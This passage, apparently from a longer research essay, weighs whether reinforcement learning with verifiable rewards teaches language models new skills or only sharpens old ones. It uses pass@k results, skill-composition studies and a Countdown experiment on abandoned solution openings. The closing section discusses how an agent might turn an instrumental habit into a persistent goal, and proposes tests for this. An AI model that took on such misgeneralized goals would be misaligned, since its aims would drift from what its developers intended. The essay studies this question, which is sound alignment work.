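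In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This alone doesn't prove that the solutions were new, because a base model with a 0.001 chance of producing a solution on each attempt would still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

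In a more informative second experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems for which all eight samples had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. They had to give each failure a reward of −1 and leave out the group comparison, which would have cancelled it. Each update only made a failed solution less likely, so the freed probability could go to solutions the model had not yet tried. The equivalent in a Go program would be to lower the ratings of familiar moves whenever all of them lose.

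They developed this into a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it ended within half a point of the base model. The method prevented the usual losses on all four benchmarks, but it clearly solved more problems only on the AIME, which is a small test.

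A model can also gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Success rates multiply across steps, so a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain how better use of existing skills can let a model find solutions it couldn't reach before. "Sharpening" and "new ability" may then describe the same change, measured per step or over the whole problem.

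Several experiments support this account, within limits. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to make a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and used arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of the chains, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

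The model may need examples of how to combine its skills before it can extend them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five problems if the model had first trained on worked chains of two. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could do the separate parts. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on separate mathematical skills but accuracy near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. These failures are consistent with the fact that a strategy earns no reward if the model never samples it. Reinforcement learning might still find such a strategy with more samples or better exploration.

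Studies of the models' internal activity do not settle whether training gives them new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that became active only during training, and presents them as evidence of new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's output much more than its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, so they could both be right. A new feature also does not necessarily mean that the model can solve a new problem.

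### Openings a model stops trying

The closest known parallel to a neglected move is in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which also used Countdown, because a program can list every solution to each puzzle. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, some solutions begin by multiplying 4 by another number and others by subtracting a number from 5. Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by opening and separately measured how often the model began with each opening and how often it finished correctly once it had.

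Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the share of puzzles the model solved in one attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. But the share of all possible solutions it found over 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The model had stopped using many openings but could still complete them. At step 275, it produced a correct solution with a chosen opening 1.8% of the time when it wrote freely, and 21.2% of the time when Zhou and Li supplied the opening. At step 50, it had succeeded 11.3% of the time when given the opening.

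There were also 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275. Given one of these openings, the later model completed it 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier one. In terms of the Go example, the prior had collapsed, but the model could still play on from the resulting position. In a tree search, a single playout would usually correct such an error, but here it could be corrected only if the model happened to write the opening.

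Countdown asks for only one solution, so losing an alternative does no harm if another works. But 33 puzzles that the model could solve at step 50 went unsolved at step 275, even after 2,048 attempts each. Zhou and Li did not test whether more training would bring the openings back, so the experiment does not show that the neglect was permanent.

The training method made a large difference. Asking the model to use a different method barely helped, but mixing some of its weights from training step 50 into its later layers raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy. Another model, fine-tuned on several worked solutions per puzzle, found 70.9% of all solutions, while a comparable model trained with GRPO found 26.8% but was more accurate with one attempt. On ordinary mathematics problems, OLMo-3, which was trained in stages ending with RLVR, became more accurate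 while keeping nearly all the variety in its first calculations.

Cai and colleagues supplied missing solutions from outside, much as KataGo's developers supplied positions. In each of three rounds, they used 256 samples per problem to find the edge of the model's ability, chose 20 problems near that edge, and had a stronger model write solutions to them. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then continued with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. These solutions contained the reasoning itself, whereas a seeded Go position leaves the program to find the right move. The result shows that a little outside help can start the loop, but not what the models could have found alone.

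### Could a preference persist in the same way?

An agent that learned to do something as a means to a goal might keep doing it after it stopped being useful, because it no longer tried anything else. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope make a related argument in their writing on shard theory. In this theory, rewards build up many influences on an agent's decisions, each active in certain situations. These influences affect what the agent does next, and so help determine which experiences train it.

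Suppose a program learns to leave a maze through a locked door. It first fetches a key. Later in its training the door is always open, and fetching the key wastes time, which lowers the reward from 1 to 0.9. The argument for a persistent preference runs as follows:

1. Rewards for leaving the maze have made fetching the key a habit.
2. The habit makes the program unlikely to walk straight to the door.
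3. A route that the program does not take earns no reward, so training does not strengthen it.
4. The program therefore keeps fetching the key, and has come to value keys for their own sake.

The first premise is ordinary reinforcement learning, which leaves open what the program has learned. The program might represent the key as a way to open the door, pursue any key it finds, or turn left at the start because the key has always been on the left.

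Zhou and Li's results support the second premise, since their model no longer began solutions that it could still complete. OLMo-3 shows that this narrowing isn't inevitable. Both cases come from mathematics, and an agent with a habit of action in a varied environment might be more likely to discover the alternative by accident.

The third premise is true of any single attempt, but whether the habit lasts depends on how the program chooses and learns. If it samples its actions and uses the simple learning rule above, it will eventually favor the direct route, because that route brings more reward whenever the program takes it. This can take a long time if the program rarely tries the direct route at first. Starting from a probability of 0.001, the route takes about 76 times as long to reach 0.5 as it does from 0.1. Only a program that always takes its highest-rated option could keep the habit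 permanently, as in the stable fixed point described earlier for search without noise.

Under group-relative training, the program learns nothing if all 16 attempts fetch the key, because they all earn the same reward, 0.9. The same would happen if the developers changed the maze so that anyone carrying a key earned 0. The habit would then fail every time, but training would not change it without a successful attempt for comparison. If one attempt does go straight to the door, it gets a weight of about 3.87 whether the other 15 earn 0.9 or 0, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a small advantage count as much as a large one.

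Even without such a loop, a program can keep a habit that is no longer useful. Its weights stay the same once training ends, so if the door is first left open after that, the program will keep fetching keys, even if it never neglected the direct route during training.

The last step does not follow from the others. A Go program that overlooks a winning move has made a mistake, but it still plays to win, and it will choose the move once its search has tried it and evaluated it correctly. The program in the maze may likewise not have keys as a goal and may just never consider the open door. In the RLVR experiments, every correct solution earns the same reward, so a model loses no reward by keeping to one. These experiments therefore can't distinguish an overlooked option from a different goal.

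To find out, researchers would have to get the program to consider the direct route without training it further, since new rewards could change a preference as easily as a habit. They could present both routes to the program and check that it correctly predicts the reward for each. If it had only overlooked the direct route, it should now take that route. If it still fetched the key after correctly predicting a lower reward for doing so, overlooking the direct route would no longer explain its choice.

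A fixed routine might still produce this behavior, so the researchers should also move the key. A program that had learned only a sequence of movements would go to the old place, while one that sought keys would look for the key in its new place, perhaps by a path it had never used. But it might seek keys only because they had usually been useful and it expected them to be useful again. To test this, the researchers could vary what the key opens. If the program made less effort when it correctly predicted that a key would open nothing, it would still be treating keys as a means. If it made the same effort for a useless key, in mazes unlike those it had trained in, that would be much stronger evidence that it valued keys for their own sake.
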